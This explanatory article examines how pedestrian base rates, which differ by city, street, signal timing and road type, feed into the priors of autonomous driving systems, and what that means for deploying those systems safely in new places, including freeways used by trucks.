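# Pedestrian base rates and the safety of driving models in new places

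## What is a pedestrian base rate, and where does a driving system use one?

A pedestrian base rate is how often pedestrians do a particular thing, such as stepping into the road against a red signal, in a stated set of people or encounters. It describes the group and uses no information about the individual. Automated vehicles depend on these rates because their software has to keep estimating what each person near the road will do next, and data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) are often not enough to determine this.

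If a driverless car approaches a man standing at the kerb of a signalled crossing with the light red for him, a sensible estimate of how likely he is to step out would be different in Strasbourg and Nagoya, even if the car's sensors recorded the same scene in both cities. For *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017) watched people cross at three places in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya. In Strasbourg, 41.9% of crossings were against the red light, compared with 2.1% in Nagoya.

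The 41.9% is a share of crossings, though, so it isn't the probability that this man steps out. It leaves out anyone who waits at the kerb for a friend and never crosses, and it can include people who arrived on green and had no red light to ignore. People often mix up the denominators of base rates. In an invented example, a car drives 10 miles and passes 200 pedestrians. Forty of them count as encounters because they are close enough to the car's path that a step into the road would force it to brake. Ten people cross ahead of the car, two of them against the signal. Red-light crossing then runs at 20% per crossing, 5% per encounter, 1% per pedestrian seen and 0.2 per mile. All four figures are correct, but the three percentages alone differ by up to a factor of 20.

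The same thing happens in real data. JAAD is one of the two video datasets that researchers use most to train crossing predictors, models that estimate whether a pedestrian will step into the road. Its core set has 495 people who cross and 191 who do not, according to *ACIT* (2025), which introduces one such predictor. That means 72% cross. The full dataset adds 2,100 bystanders, most of them far from the road, which lowers the share to 18% even though nobody's behavior has changed. In PIE, the other common dataset, 512 people cross and 1,322 do not, or 28%, as Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos report in *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction*.

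The event also needs a precise definition. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that PIE's labels separate the intention to cross from the act. Some people intend to cross and then wait. The definition also needs a time window, because far fewer people will step out within one second than within one minute.

Per-mile figures also depend on exposure, the number of opportunities for a conflict. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The city later counted foot traffic there for the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and found 66 pedestrians in 24 hours on about 500 feet of road. A musical event nearby probably raised the count. The count gives a rough idea of how often a car could meet someone on that stretch, but it doesn't show how many of the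 66 crossed the road.

### From base rate to prediction

A base rate is how often pedestrians behave a certain way in a particular context, defined by the place, road type, time, signal state and traffic in which somebody counted. A prior is the probability the driving software assigns to that behaviour before it uses sensor data about the particular pedestrian. The two can differ, and most of the trouble with moving a driving system to a new city starts with that difference.

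Bayes' rule connects the prior to the final estimate, and it is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. (A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4.) In words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. In symbols, with *C* for "this pedestrian will cross" and *x* for what the sensors show:

$$\frac{P(C \mid x)}{P(\text{not } C \mid x)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(x \mid C)}{P(x \mid \text{not } C)}$$

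The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the pedestrian will cross than if they won't. A person striding towards the kerb and looking at a gap in traffic produces a high ratio. Someone standing still, half hidden by a parked van, produces a ratio near 1, so the estimate stays close to the prior.

A trained crossing predictor goes directly from sensor data to an estimate of whether a pedestrian will cross, without doing this multiplication. The prior ends up somewhere in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

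### The parts of a driving system, and its limits

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical design as a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a safe and comfortable path, and a control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can inspect the output of each module, but errors accumulate from one module to the next, as *OEL-AD* (2025) notes.

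An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one network that takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration. Its developers train the whole network together, so errors in the final driving lead to adjustments in every layer. Such a model may never produce a separate probability that a person will cross. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that the label "end-to-end" has become loose, and some current systems are hybrids. For example, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a model that learns end to end but still outputs explicit objects and road-map elements, with a separate layer on the vehicle that checks each planned path.

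Each of these systems has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. This definition comes from the standard SAE J3016, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) adds that the conditions can include time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. Under Uber's test ODD in Tempe, for example, the cars could drive themselves only on routes the company had mapped, at up to 45 mph, on urban and rural roads but not highways, in most weather except heavy rain and snow, by day or night. These limits don't cover what pedestrians do, so two streets can both satisfy an ODD of this kind and have very different base rates.

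### Where the priors sit

Hand-written rules are the easiest priors to find because engineers write them directly into the code. Anyone reading Uber's code, for example, could see the assumption that people cross at crosswalks. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and assigned a goal to objects in most classes. A vehicle in a travel lane was generally assigned the goal of driving along that lane. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal, though the software could still project a midblock crossing from the person's measured speed, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

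According to the log the NTSB published, the software never classified the woman killed in Tempe as a pedestrian, so the pedestrian rule never applied to her and is hard to blame for her death. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and discarded the record of her movement at each switch. It applied the lane rule instead, repeatedly predicting that she would travel along the left lane when she was walking across it.

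A rule for how long a car waits also includes a prior about whether a pedestrian will cross. The crosswalk module of Autoware, an open-source driving system, makes the car stop for someone standing near a crosswalk, then cancels the yield after a set time on the assumption that the person does not intend to walk. According to Autoware's *behavior velocity crosswalk module*, the wait depends on the person's distance from the crosswalk. An operator can read those settings and change them for a city where people hesitate longer.

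Rules like these use map features. The software uses a detailed map of crosswalks, kerbs and signals to predict where people will be in the road. But a map of crosswalks is a poor guide to where people cross. On N. Mill Avenue, the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet from the crash site, and the median had a brick layout that looked like a footpath, along with four signs forbidding pedestrians to cross. Engineers can inspect the map, but if a learned model takes it as input, it is harder to see how much a painted crosswalk raises the model's estimate of how likely a pedestrian is.

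Braking thresholds partly reflect an assumption about how often hazards occur. Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking too abruptly. It then held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators that it added the pause because it was concerned about false alarms. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends partly on how many alarms are false, and therefore on how often people actually walk into the road. That frequency may not be recorded anywhere, even though the threshold is in the settings.

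Simulation requires further assumptions about how pedestrians behave. Waymo (2026) reports billions of miles of virtual driving, and the pedestrians in those miles need some rule or model to determine what they do. CARLA's *Generate Pedestrian Navigation* explains that pedestrians in this open-source simulator walk freely on pavements, use crosswalks as a second option and stay off grass unless the user specifies a percentage who may walk on it. Other tests fix the behaviour in advance. In Foretellix's *Crossing person*, a ready-made scenario for testing vehicles, a person always crosses, and the coverage report tracks the person's speed, distance, age group and gender. Passing this test is evidence that the car can handle that kind of crossing, but not evidence of how often it will meet one.

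The company that owns a simulator can inspect its settings, including the rates that simulated people follow. If the simulator is also used for training, those rates can shape the model's weights, where they are harder to inspect. Waymo, for example, uses its simulator for reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards or penalties for its actions.

Priors are hardest to see in training itself. A model trained on labelled video fits the share of crossers in that video unless its developers adjust for this, as they usually do. A common method is the class weight, which makes mistakes on the rarer class count for more. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual formula, which divides the total number of clips by the number of classes times the number of clips in the class. With 31,127 non-crossing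 and 24,583 crossing clips, the weights are 0.8949 and 1.1331. These give each class the same total weight, so training proceeds as if half of all pedestrians cross, although only 44% of the clips show a crossing. Even the 44% doesn't measure how often pedestrians cross on real streets, because the training set mixed JAAD footage with clips from the CARLA simulator, and the developers had repeated the JAAD clips six times so that the simulated ones would not dominate.

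Others discard data instead. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) starts from 2,486 crossing and 3,561 yielding samples, recorded in virtual reality, and drops yielding samples at random to balance the two classes. Such steps are reasonable if the aim is a model that does not ignore the rarer class, but they mean that the model's raw output may not match the probability of crossing on any actual street. The formula or the discarded samples are easy to look up in the training code, but the prior that results from them and the rest of training isn't written down anywhere.

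Results from Kotseruba and colleagues suggest that the mix of pedestrians matters. When they used the full JAAD set, which includes bystanders, scores rose by 10 to 20% on every measure. But the share of crossing pedestrians whom all three of their leading models got wrong also rose, from 3% to 10%. Most of the gain came from people on the pavement whom no driver would worry about. I would not attribute all of this to frequency, because the team had applied class weights and the added bystanders also look different from people at the kerb.

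End-to-end models learn priors less directly. In the two-step training that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, a model first learns to copy human drivers. It may never receive a label for crossing, so it learns from how drivers in the training cities slowed, or didn't, for someone at the kerb, and those drivers had local habits and expectations. The second step uses reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous events, including unusual pedestrian behaviour, and the developers choose how often those events appear. Engineers can't read the prior directly from the finished network, so the practical way to find it is to run the model on many recorded scenes and compare its behaviour with what the pedestrians did. A hybrid design helps only partly, because engineers can check that the system registered a pedestrian at a given spot, but what it predicted the pedestrian would do is still encoded in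 the weights.

### Three ways a new place can differ

A wrong prior is only one of the things that can go wrong in a move, and statisticians have names for the others.

Prior shift (also called label shift) is a change in how common each behaviour is, while the cues that accompany each behaviour stay the same. For example, people about to cross on red might lean forward and watch for a gap in both cities, but one city has many more of them. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that Bayes' theorem is enough to adjust the model's outputs if the new frequencies are available.

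Covariate shift is a change in the system's inputs but not in the behaviour that a given input implies. Night driving is a likely example. Takken and You (2026), in *NightSteps*, point out that developers have trained crossing predictors largely on daytime footage, and they assembled night-time dashcam video from six cities to test how the predictors perform in the dark. A dimly lit pedestrian stepping off the kerb is still about to cross, but the model's training footage included few dimly lit pedestrians.

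Conditional shift is a change in what a given sight implies about behaviour. On one street, a person standing a pace out from the kerb is about to walk, while on another they are looking for the bus. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) calls this concept shift, and *Shift Happens* describes it as hard to adapt to because the relationship has changed in an unknown way. Updating a model with the new place's frequencies is not enough to correct it.

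Real moves probably involve all three. The credit-scoring paper helps to explain why by distinguishing problems where the outcome produces the evidence, as a disease produces symptoms, from problems where the evidence produces the outcome. Pedestrians fit both patterns, because a decision to cross produces the lean and the glance, while a red light or a long gap in traffic helps to produce the decision. Prior shift suits the first pattern much better than the second.

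Footage alone may also not be enough to tell the shifts apart. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prior shift from covariate shift. If cameras in a new city record more people leaning forward at the kerb, the city may have more people about to cross, or just more people who lean. To find out which, someone has to record who then steps into the road.

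## How much does pedestrian behaviour vary between and within cities?

Most published base rates come from researchers who film a crossing and count who walks when. Pelé and colleagues used this method to find that 41.9% of crossings in Strasbourg and 2.1% in Nagoya were made on red. They filmed seven sites, each for an hour a day over six working days, at various times between 2011 and 2015. Every site had a 50 km/h limit and enough foot traffic for ten or more people to cross together. From each day's film, the team picked two ten-minute periods at random and recorded everyone who crossed except tourists and cyclists, for a total of 3,814 crossings in Strasbourg and 1,631 in Nagoya. Leaving out tourists makes the comparison of residents cleaner, but a driverless car will also meet tourists, for example outside a railway station.

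When the team excluded everyone who had arrived on green, the rates rose to 76.3% in Strasbourg and 5.7% in Nagoya. The two sets of figures imply that about 55% of the people who crossed in Strasbourg had arrived on red, against about 37% in Nagoya. So part of the original gap comes from when people reached the kerb, which depends on signal timing, rather than from what they did there. The 76.3% and 5.7% rates are better starting figures for a pedestrian standing at a red light.

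*Different risk thresholds in pedestrian road crossing behaviour* (Sueur, Class and colleagues, 2013), an earlier comparison of France and Japan, reports illegal crossing rates of 67% and about 7%. Sueur and colleagues watched one crossing with a signal and one without in each of Strasbourg and Inuyama (rather than Nagoya), and counted only people crossing alone. Pelé and colleagues compare the two studies and conclude that company makes people more law-abiding, since the French rate falls from 67% among people on their own to 41.9% among everybody.

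That inference is shaky. The Japanese figures come from different cities, and the earlier study covered only one signalled crossing in each city. The percentages may also have different denominators. If the 67% describes people who met a red light, the comparable figure in the later study is 76.3%, and the presence of others would seem to make Strasbourg's pedestrians slightly bolder.

Pedestrians at the crossings without signals differed in gap acceptance, meaning the choice of a time gap between vehicles in which to cross. According to Miller (2013), in *Culture Influences Pedestrian Behavior at Crosswalks, Study Says*, people in Strasbourg stepped out when the gap was 9 seconds or longer, while in Inuyama the threshold was 16 seconds. Respect for signals can't explain this difference, because there was no red light to obey. A system that had learned Inuyama's threshold would expect a pedestrian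 in Strasbourg to let a 10-second gap go by, and it would often be wrong.

### Following other people

Imitation also differs between the two countries. About twice as many pedestrians followed somebody across on red in Strasbourg as in Nagoya. On green, the first person set off sooner in Strasbourg, but the others followed in quicker succession in Nagoya. Pelé, Deneubourg and Sueur later simulated French and Japanese crossings in *Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossings*, and reproduced what people did using only each person's own motivation to cross and a tendency to imitate. For the Japanese pedestrians, imitation at a red light depended on how many people were waiting as well as how many were crossing, so a waiting crowd probably helps to keep others on the kerb.

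This matters for a crossing predictor because five people at a kerb are not five independent cases. Suppose each has a 5.7% chance of stepping out on red. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one steps out is about 25%. If they all wait or all go together, it stays at 5.7%. The rate per person is the same in both cases, but the car has to brake more than four times as often in the first.

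People who step off the kerb don't always cross. *The light is red* compares French and Japanese pedestrians who start to cross on red and then hesitate. It reports that more of these pedestrians turned back than sped up, and that the hesitation lasted longer in Japan.

Men crossed on red more often than women in the 2017 study, 40.6% against 25.7%, but those figures pool the two countries. Only about 34 of the 1,636 red-light crossings took place in Nagoya, so the gap almost entirely reflects behaviour in Strasbourg. At the crossings without signals, however, Sueur and colleagues found that men took more risks than women only in Japan. It would be unwise to use the same gender adjustment in a model for every city.

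### Twenty blocks around Washington

With seven crossings in two cities, it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the countries, the cities or the particular corners. Pelé and colleagues attribute it mainly to culture, though they call for counts at more sites in the same countries. In a much larger American count, the US Federal Highway Administration (2014) used traffic cameras to study 20 blocks, each with a marked crosswalk at both ends. Observers coded more than 70,000 daytime crossings, either in one signalled crosswalk or on the road between the two crosswalks. All 20 blocks were in the Washington, DC, metropolitan area, according to a summary by the Federal Highway Administration (2013), so the results can't reflect differences between American cities.

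The share of people who crossed away from any intersection ranged from 3.0% to 36.6%. The agency also counted every crossing that people did not complete inside the marked crosswalk during the walk phase. It calls these "rule-breaking" for convenience, although some are legal in some states. They made up 6.6% of crossings on one block and 71.6% on another.

Both of those blocks are on H Street Northwest, separated only by the stretch from 15th to 16th Street. The street is one-way at both sites and carries about 15,100 vehicles a day, but the signals are very different. At 14th Street, where the rate was 6.6%, the walk phase lasts 53 seconds and the don't-walk phase 50. At Connecticut Avenue, next to the park in front of the White House, pedestrians get 10 seconds to walk and then wait 89 seconds. Crossing 50 feet of road in 10 seconds requires a walking speed of 5 feet per second, while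 federal guidance assumes 3.5. The people may differ too, since one block is mostly offices and the other draws visitors, but a signal like the one at Connecticut Avenue will produce a lot of "rule-breaking" among people with ordinary habits.

This measure is broader than the one from Strasbourg and Nagoya because it includes people who cross mid-block or finish late. The agency's site-by-site figures can be used to calculate a closer match, the share of people in the crosswalk who set off on don't-walk. It was 57% at Connecticut Avenue, 45% at another site, and 2% or less at four more. So within a single metropolitan area, some sites had rates similar to Nagoya's and a couple exceeded the Strasbourg average.

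The comparison is a little unfair, because the extremes of 20 sites tend to be further apart than averages over three or four sites, and some of the 20 had few pedestrians. Street corners within Strasbourg may also differ a lot from each other, which would be another reason not to describe a city with one number.

Even a city's average depends on whether you weight crossings or sites equally. Across the first 15 Washington sites, 7.3% of all crossings took place away from an intersection, but the average of the 15 site rates is 14.4%. The pooled figure is lower because busy downtown blocks, where most people used the crosswalk, supplied most of the pedestrians and hours of video. The 7.3% figure would be a poor guide for a car that drives mostly on quieter streets.

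### What the street does

The Federal Highway Administration looked for features of the 20 blocks that correlated with these differences. On wider roads, more people crossed entirely within the walk phase (a correlation of 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Blocks with more physical barriers between pavement and road had fewer mid-block crossings (−0.50). Where the walk phase was shorter, more people crossed mid-block against the traffic (−0.46). On one-way streets, 16.8% of crossings took place in the crosswalk entirely during the don't-walk phase, compared with 3.9% on two-way streets.

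The agency tested many features against many kinds of crossing at 20 sites and discussed only the significant results, so some of them are probably due to chance. The result for width is easier to believe because Pelé and colleagues also found fewer red-light crossings on roads with more lanes. The block of H Street at Connecticut Avenue raises the one-way average, but without it the average is still about 12%, three times the two-way figure.

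Medians appear in the agency's explanations of unusual sites, but not among the correlations. These explanations are plausible but rest on observation, since nobody interviewed the pedestrians. The block where 36.6% of people crossed away from the intersection has a wide grass median, and the most direct route from a Metro station to the houses opposite crosses the road mid-block. People could cross half the road, wait on the grass and then cross the other half.

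On Rhode Island Avenue, about as many people crossed at a junction with no markings as at the signalled crosswalk nearby. *Human Factors Assessment of Pedestrian Roadway Crossing Behavior* (2014), the agency's full report, notes that the end of the median there looks like a pavement, and that 41% of the people crossing at this junction waited on it. The brick median at the Tempe crash site looked similar.

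A block can also have few mid-block crossings but many crossings against the signal. The site with the lowest share of mid-block crossings, 3.0%, is a short block of 19th Street with planters and concrete benches along the pavement. Almost 19% of its crossings took place in the crosswalk entirely during don't-walk, one of the highest shares in the study. The agency suspects that the cause is a left-turn arrow that pedestrians can't see. They see that the cross traffic has a red light, assume their own signal is about to change, and start crossing as cars begin to turn through the crosswalk. If that is right, a better-placed signal could change the base rate even with the same pedestrians.

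The agency then built a model that predicts from street features whether someone will cross at the crosswalk or mid-block. It kept eight of 16 candidate features, including traffic volume, bus stops, barriers, road width and the distance between crosswalks. On average it was right 90% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing "crosswalk", which would be right about 86% of the time at the average site. Street features are useful for deciding which blocks to observe, but direct observation is still needed.

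### Crossing against the signal is not the same as crossing in front of a car

Measured rates of mid-block crossing depend heavily on how a study defines it. Researchers in Utah filmed 47 crosswalks at 39 sets of signals and recorded 5,589 crossing events. Only 2–3% of people crossed mid-block, far below the 13.9% average for the Washington sites. But the Utah study counted a crossing as mid-block only if it was near a signalled intersection and more than a car length or two from the crosswalk, while the Washington cameras covered the whole block. The Utah mid-block crossings were also clustered, with one crosswalk in Salt Lake City accounting for 57 of the 124.

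Crossing on a steady don't-walk signal was much more common in Utah, at 22%. Many of these people had not pressed the button, and they walked parallel to traffic that had a green light. Only about 6% spent more than five seconds in the road while vehicles that could cross their path had a green. The 6% rate is more relevant to a planner than the 22%. Neither average is a good guide to the study's one mid-block signal, where 78% started on don't-walk and 58% spent more than five seconds in the road while conflicting traffic had a green.

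The Washington data support the same conclusion. At the first eight sites, two-thirds of the people who crossed away from an intersection did so when their path didn't conflict with traffic. Across all 20 sites, pedestrians ran, stopped short or changed direction in an average of 8.9% of "rule-breaking" crossings, while drivers braked hard or swerved in 0.19%. Many of these pedestrians judge traffic quite carefully. A driving system will brake far too often if it assumes they will all step into its path, but it will eventually hit someone if it assumes they will all stop.

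### Hours, people and laws

Base rates can vary over time at the same corner, and between corners in the same city. *Pedestrian Injury and Human Behaviour* (Cinnamon, Schuurman and Hameed, 2011) studied seven signalled intersections in Vancouver that had unusually many pedestrian injuries. Observers counted people who started crossing on a flashing or steady hand signal, or who crossed outside the markings. Of 9,808 pedestrians, 21% did so, ranging from 10.7% at Georgia and Burrard to 38.9% at Hastings and Commercial. Because the team chose intersections with many injuries, the 21% is not an estimate for Vancouver as a whole.

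At Broadway and Commercial, 43.0% of pedestrians broke one of these rules in the morning rush hour and 24.6% in the evening. About a quarter of the morning pedestrians crossed outside the markings, compared with 5% in the evening, when the main violation was entering on the flashing hand. The two counts covered 575 and 1,104 people, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. But each count comes from one 20-minute window on one day, and people imitate each other, so a couple of late buses might account for much of the gap.

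In Washington, by contrast, the Federal Highway Administration found no significant difference in pedestrian behaviour by hour or weekday at its first eight sites, so it coded fewer hours at later ones. It did not study nights. In Utah, mid-block crossing was more likely between midnight and 6 a.m. and in warmer weather. An operator that launches a night service using daytime counts is therefore relying on evidence from the wrong time of day.

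Waiting time is another cue that is hard to interpret. Pelé and colleagues found that people who had waited longer hesitated less before following someone across on red, but in Utah, people who had waited longer were less likely to break a rule. Both can be true. Each person may grow less patient while waiting, but those willing to cross on red tend to leave early, so the people left at the kerb are increasingly the patient ones. A model that learns only from the people still waiting could easily misjudge the effect of a longer red light.

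There is less evidence on age and disability. In the French and Japanese data, people between 20 and 30 crossed on red most often. In Utah, people walking with a child were less likely to cross against the signal. Wheelchairs were in the same category as bicycles, scooters and skateboards in the Utah data, so that group's lower rate of mid-block crossing is weak evidence about disabled pedestrians. Walking speed is more informative. Timing signals for 3.5 feet per second instead of 4 would give another 5–6% of the Utah pedestrians, many of them older adults, enough time to cross. Someone still in the road when the signal changes may have set off legally. A base rate for "crossing on red" that includes these slow walkers mixes them with people who set off on red, and a car should treat the two groups differently.

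Jaywalking laws also change. Since 2023, California has barred police from stopping people for jaywalking unless there is an immediate danger of a collision, and New York City legalised it in 2025. Where police rarely enforced the old rule, people may behave much as before. Still, a change in the law is a good reason to repeat the counts, as is a new median or a retimed signal. The Vancouver counts date from 2009 and the first 15 Washington sites from 2012, so their exact percentages may be out of date even if corners still differ as much.

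### Why the unit should be the context

The table shows the ranges. Rows that use different definitions aren't directly comparable, and the French and Japanese rows show city averages, while the others show single sites.

| Place | What the observers counted | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya and Strasbourg (Pelé and colleagues) | Crossings on red, among all crossings | 2.1% | 41.9% |
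| Nagoya and Strasbourg (Pelé and colleagues) | Crossings on red, among people who arrived on red | 5.7% | 76.3% |
| Washington area, 20 blocks (Federal Highway Administration) | Starts on don't-walk, among crossings in the crosswalk | 0.2% | 57% |
| Washington area, 20 blocks (Federal Highway Administration) | Crossings away from an intersection | 3.0% | 36.6% |
| Vancouver, 7 injury hotspots (Cinnamon and colleagues) | Entering on a flashing or steady hand, or crossing outside the markings | 10.7% | 38.9% |
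| Utah, crosswalks with at least 50 crossings | Starts on steady don't-walk | 1% | 78% |

Even with the American and Canadian evidence, country clearly matters. The rates were 76.3% and 5.7% at crossings that the researchers chose for their similar traffic. But an operator who moves across Washington, or just a few blocks along H Street, can meet a comparable change. A single crossing rate for Washington would be too high for some corners and far too low for others. A useful rate therefore has to be specific to the context, including details as fine as the signal timing.

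Splitting the data by intersection and time of day leaves small samples. At Hastings and Commercial in Vancouver, the off-peak violation rate was 58.6%, the highest of any period at any of the seven intersections, but it is based on only 70 people. Even if they all acted independently, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 47% to 70%. Most corners in a city have no count. An operator therefore has to group corners by features that seem to matter, such as the length of the walk phase, the width of the road and whether there is a median to wait on, and then check whether pedestrians behave similarly at the corners within each group.

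## How do highways and truck stops differ from city streets?

On a single delivery, a driverless truck may cover a few miles of city streets, several hundred miles of interstate and the parking lot of a truck stop. An interstate is a US highway that vehicles enter and leave only by ramps, and pedestrians are generally banned from it. People are on foot in all three places, but for different reasons. The table compares the three, with a dense city district as the reference case. Its entries are rough because nobody appears to have published comparable encounter rates.

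| | Dense city district | Interstate or other freeway | Truck stop or freight yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters per mile | Many | Almost none on most miles, with clusters in a few places | Probably many, over a very short distance |
| Reasons for being on foot | Errands, commuting, leisure | Breakdowns, road work, emergencies, getting to the other side | Walking to and from the cab, checking or coupling a trailer |
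| Where people walk | Pavements and crosswalks, sometimes mid-block | Shoulders, medians, work zones, across the lanes | Anywhere between parked vehicles |
| Vehicle speed | About 20–30 mph | About 50–80 mph | Often below 10 mph |
| Lighting | Usually street lights | Often none | Varies from lot to lot |
| Cost of failing to react | Injury, sometimes death | Usually death | Crushing by a heavy vehicle, even at low speed |

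### Who is on foot on a freeway

In 2024, 7,080 pedestrians died in US traffic crashes, according to *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) breaks down the same federal records by type of road. It counts 849 deaths on interstates and 313 on other freeways and expressways, for a total of 1,162, or 16.6% of deaths on a known type of road.

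The share of pedestrian deaths that happen on freeways has probably grown. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Land use plays a role in pedestrian freeway fatalities* (2019) reports 2,518 pedestrian deaths on freeways from 2015 to 2017, about 14% of all pedestrian deaths in those years.

Another 2,651 people died in 2024 on principal arterials. Many drivers would also call these roads highways, but they have driveways and ordinary junctions. A truck usually has to take roads like these to reach the ramp, so "highway" is too broad to treat as a single context.

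Wang and Cicchino (2020), in *Fatal pedestrian crashes on interstates and other freeways in the United States*, analysed federal records for 2015 to 2017 and found that 42% of the pedestrians killed on freeways were crossing them. Only 18% died in crashes related to a disabled vehicle. Jackson and colleagues omit people crossing, the largest group, when they describe those who die on freeways as stranded motorists, construction workers, first responders and tow-truck drivers.

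More recent figures support the same conclusion. Jackson and colleagues report 4,170 crashes involving people crossing expressways, 56.7% of them fatal, which implies about 2,360 deaths. They give the period as five years in one place and as 2019 to 2024 in another, so the average is between 390 and 470 deaths a year. That would be 34–41% of the freeway total for 2024.

Road workers and responders are harder to count. CDC's *Pedestrian Worker Safety* reports that vehicles killed 2,258 workers on foot from 2014 to 2020, about 323 a year. The total includes people on city streets, farms and mining sites, so the number on freeways must be smaller. This group still matters for driving systems because tow operators, police officers and firefighters often work right beside fast traffic.

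People crossing freeways and people with broken-down cars tend to die in different places. Wang and Cicchino found that 81% of the crossing deaths were on urban roads and 49% happened between 6 p.m. and midnight. Of the deaths related to disabled vehicles, 37% were on roads with speed limits of 70 mph or more. Of the fatal crossings in California where they checked land use, 58% were at points with homes on one side of the freeway and something else, such as shops, on the other.

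One such place is on Interstate 35 in Austin, Texas, where 13 pedestrians had died in 2019 by mid-December. A police detective told IIHS about a persistent hot spot there, with cheap motels on one side of the freeway and fast-food restaurants on the other. As with city corners, one average for all freeways would hide places like this.

### Why death counts don't give the prior

Crossing a freeway is much more dangerous than standing beside a car, so people who cross are overrepresented among the dead, and the 42% overstates the chance that somebody on the shoulder will cross. If, for illustration, a person crossing were 100 times as likely to die as a person beside a disabled vehicle, the 42% and 18% shares would imply about 43 people with disabled vehicles for every person crossing. A truck that used 42% as its prior probability of crossing would brake for almost everybody it passed.

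The same cues also mean different things on highways, which makes this a conditional shift. In a city, someone standing at the edge of the road and watching traffic is often waiting to cross. On a freeway shoulder, someone doing this is more likely to be waiting for a tow truck, although they might step into the lane to reach the driver's door.

The risk of a conflict between a car and a pedestrian can depend heavily on what the pedestrian is doing. For *Pedestrian Behavior Analysis Using 110-Car Naturalistic Driving Data in USA*, Du, Yang and colleagues put cameras in volunteers' cars around Indianapolis and had analysts look for potential conflicts with people on foot. They found potential conflicts in 11.2% of the clips that showed someone getting into or out of a vehicle, compared with 2.9% of the clips that showed someone standing. The 11.2% figure comes from only 206 clips, most of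 them presumably not filmed on freeways. Still, the difference suggests that a driving system should treat a person at an open car door differently from one who is standing still.

Alcohol may make pedestrians' behaviour harder to predict. Of the people who died while crossing freeways, 40% had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 g/dL, the legal limit for drivers in most US states, compared with 22% of those who died in disabled-vehicle crashes. These percentages are uncertain because as many as a third of the alcohol figures for interstate deaths are estimates rather than laboratory results, according to Streetsblog USA's *Why 20% of pedestrians deaths are on freeways* (2022).

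### How "almost never" becomes one death in six

A driver can cover hundreds of miles of freeway without seeing anyone on foot, yet about one in six US pedestrian deaths happens on freeways. This is possible because deaths per mile depend on the number of encounters per mile, the chance that an encounter ends in a collision, and the chance that the collision is fatal. Encounters are very rare on freeways, but a collision there is very likely to be fatal.

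Freeways also carry a lot of traffic. Americans drove roughly 3,290 billion miles in 2024, based on figures in Jackson and colleagues. If freeways carried about a third of that, the rate would be one pedestrian death per 940 million freeway miles, or about 40% of the rate on all other roads. Most drivers would expect a much larger gap because they so rarely see pedestrians on freeways. If encounters with pedestrians were 400 times rarer per mile on freeways than on other roads, for example, each freeway encounter would be about 160 times as likely to end in a death.

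The 400 is invented because there is no good measurement. Jackson and colleagues say the US has no high-quality national data on how far people walk. An earlier study of interstate deaths, *Pedestrian fatalities interstate highways United States 1993 2012*, also had no exposure data for pedestrians.

The Indianapolis footage provides the closest figure to an encounter rate. Du and colleagues had processed about 540,000 miles of driving and found 9,097 clips with pedestrians, or about one every 60 miles. The true rate is probably higher, because software searched the video first and would have missed some people. The figure also combines every type of road, so it can't show how rare encounters are on freeways.

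A long run without incidents on freeways is therefore weak evidence that a truck handles pedestrians safely. The truck could drive 100,000 freeway miles and meet very few people who step into its lane.

### Fast vehicles have to decide earlier

The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes take effect and *a* is the deceleration. The next table assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² and a loaded truck that brakes at 4 m/s². The last column shows how many seconds before reaching the person the vehicle has to commit to braking.

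| Vehicle and speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total | Latest decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 25 mph | 5.6 m | 8.9 m | about 15 m | 1.3 s |
| Car at 65 mph | 14.5 m | 60.3 m | about 75 m | 2.6 s |
| Loaded truck at 65 mph | 14.5 m | 105.5 m | about 120 m | 4.1 s |

These assumptions are fairly generous. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin et al., 2026) estimates that a fully loaded truck at 120 km/h (75 mph) needs 150–200 m to stop. The formula gives 156 m at that speed, near the bottom of the range. A wet road would increase the distance, and each extra second of delay adds 29 m at 65 mph.

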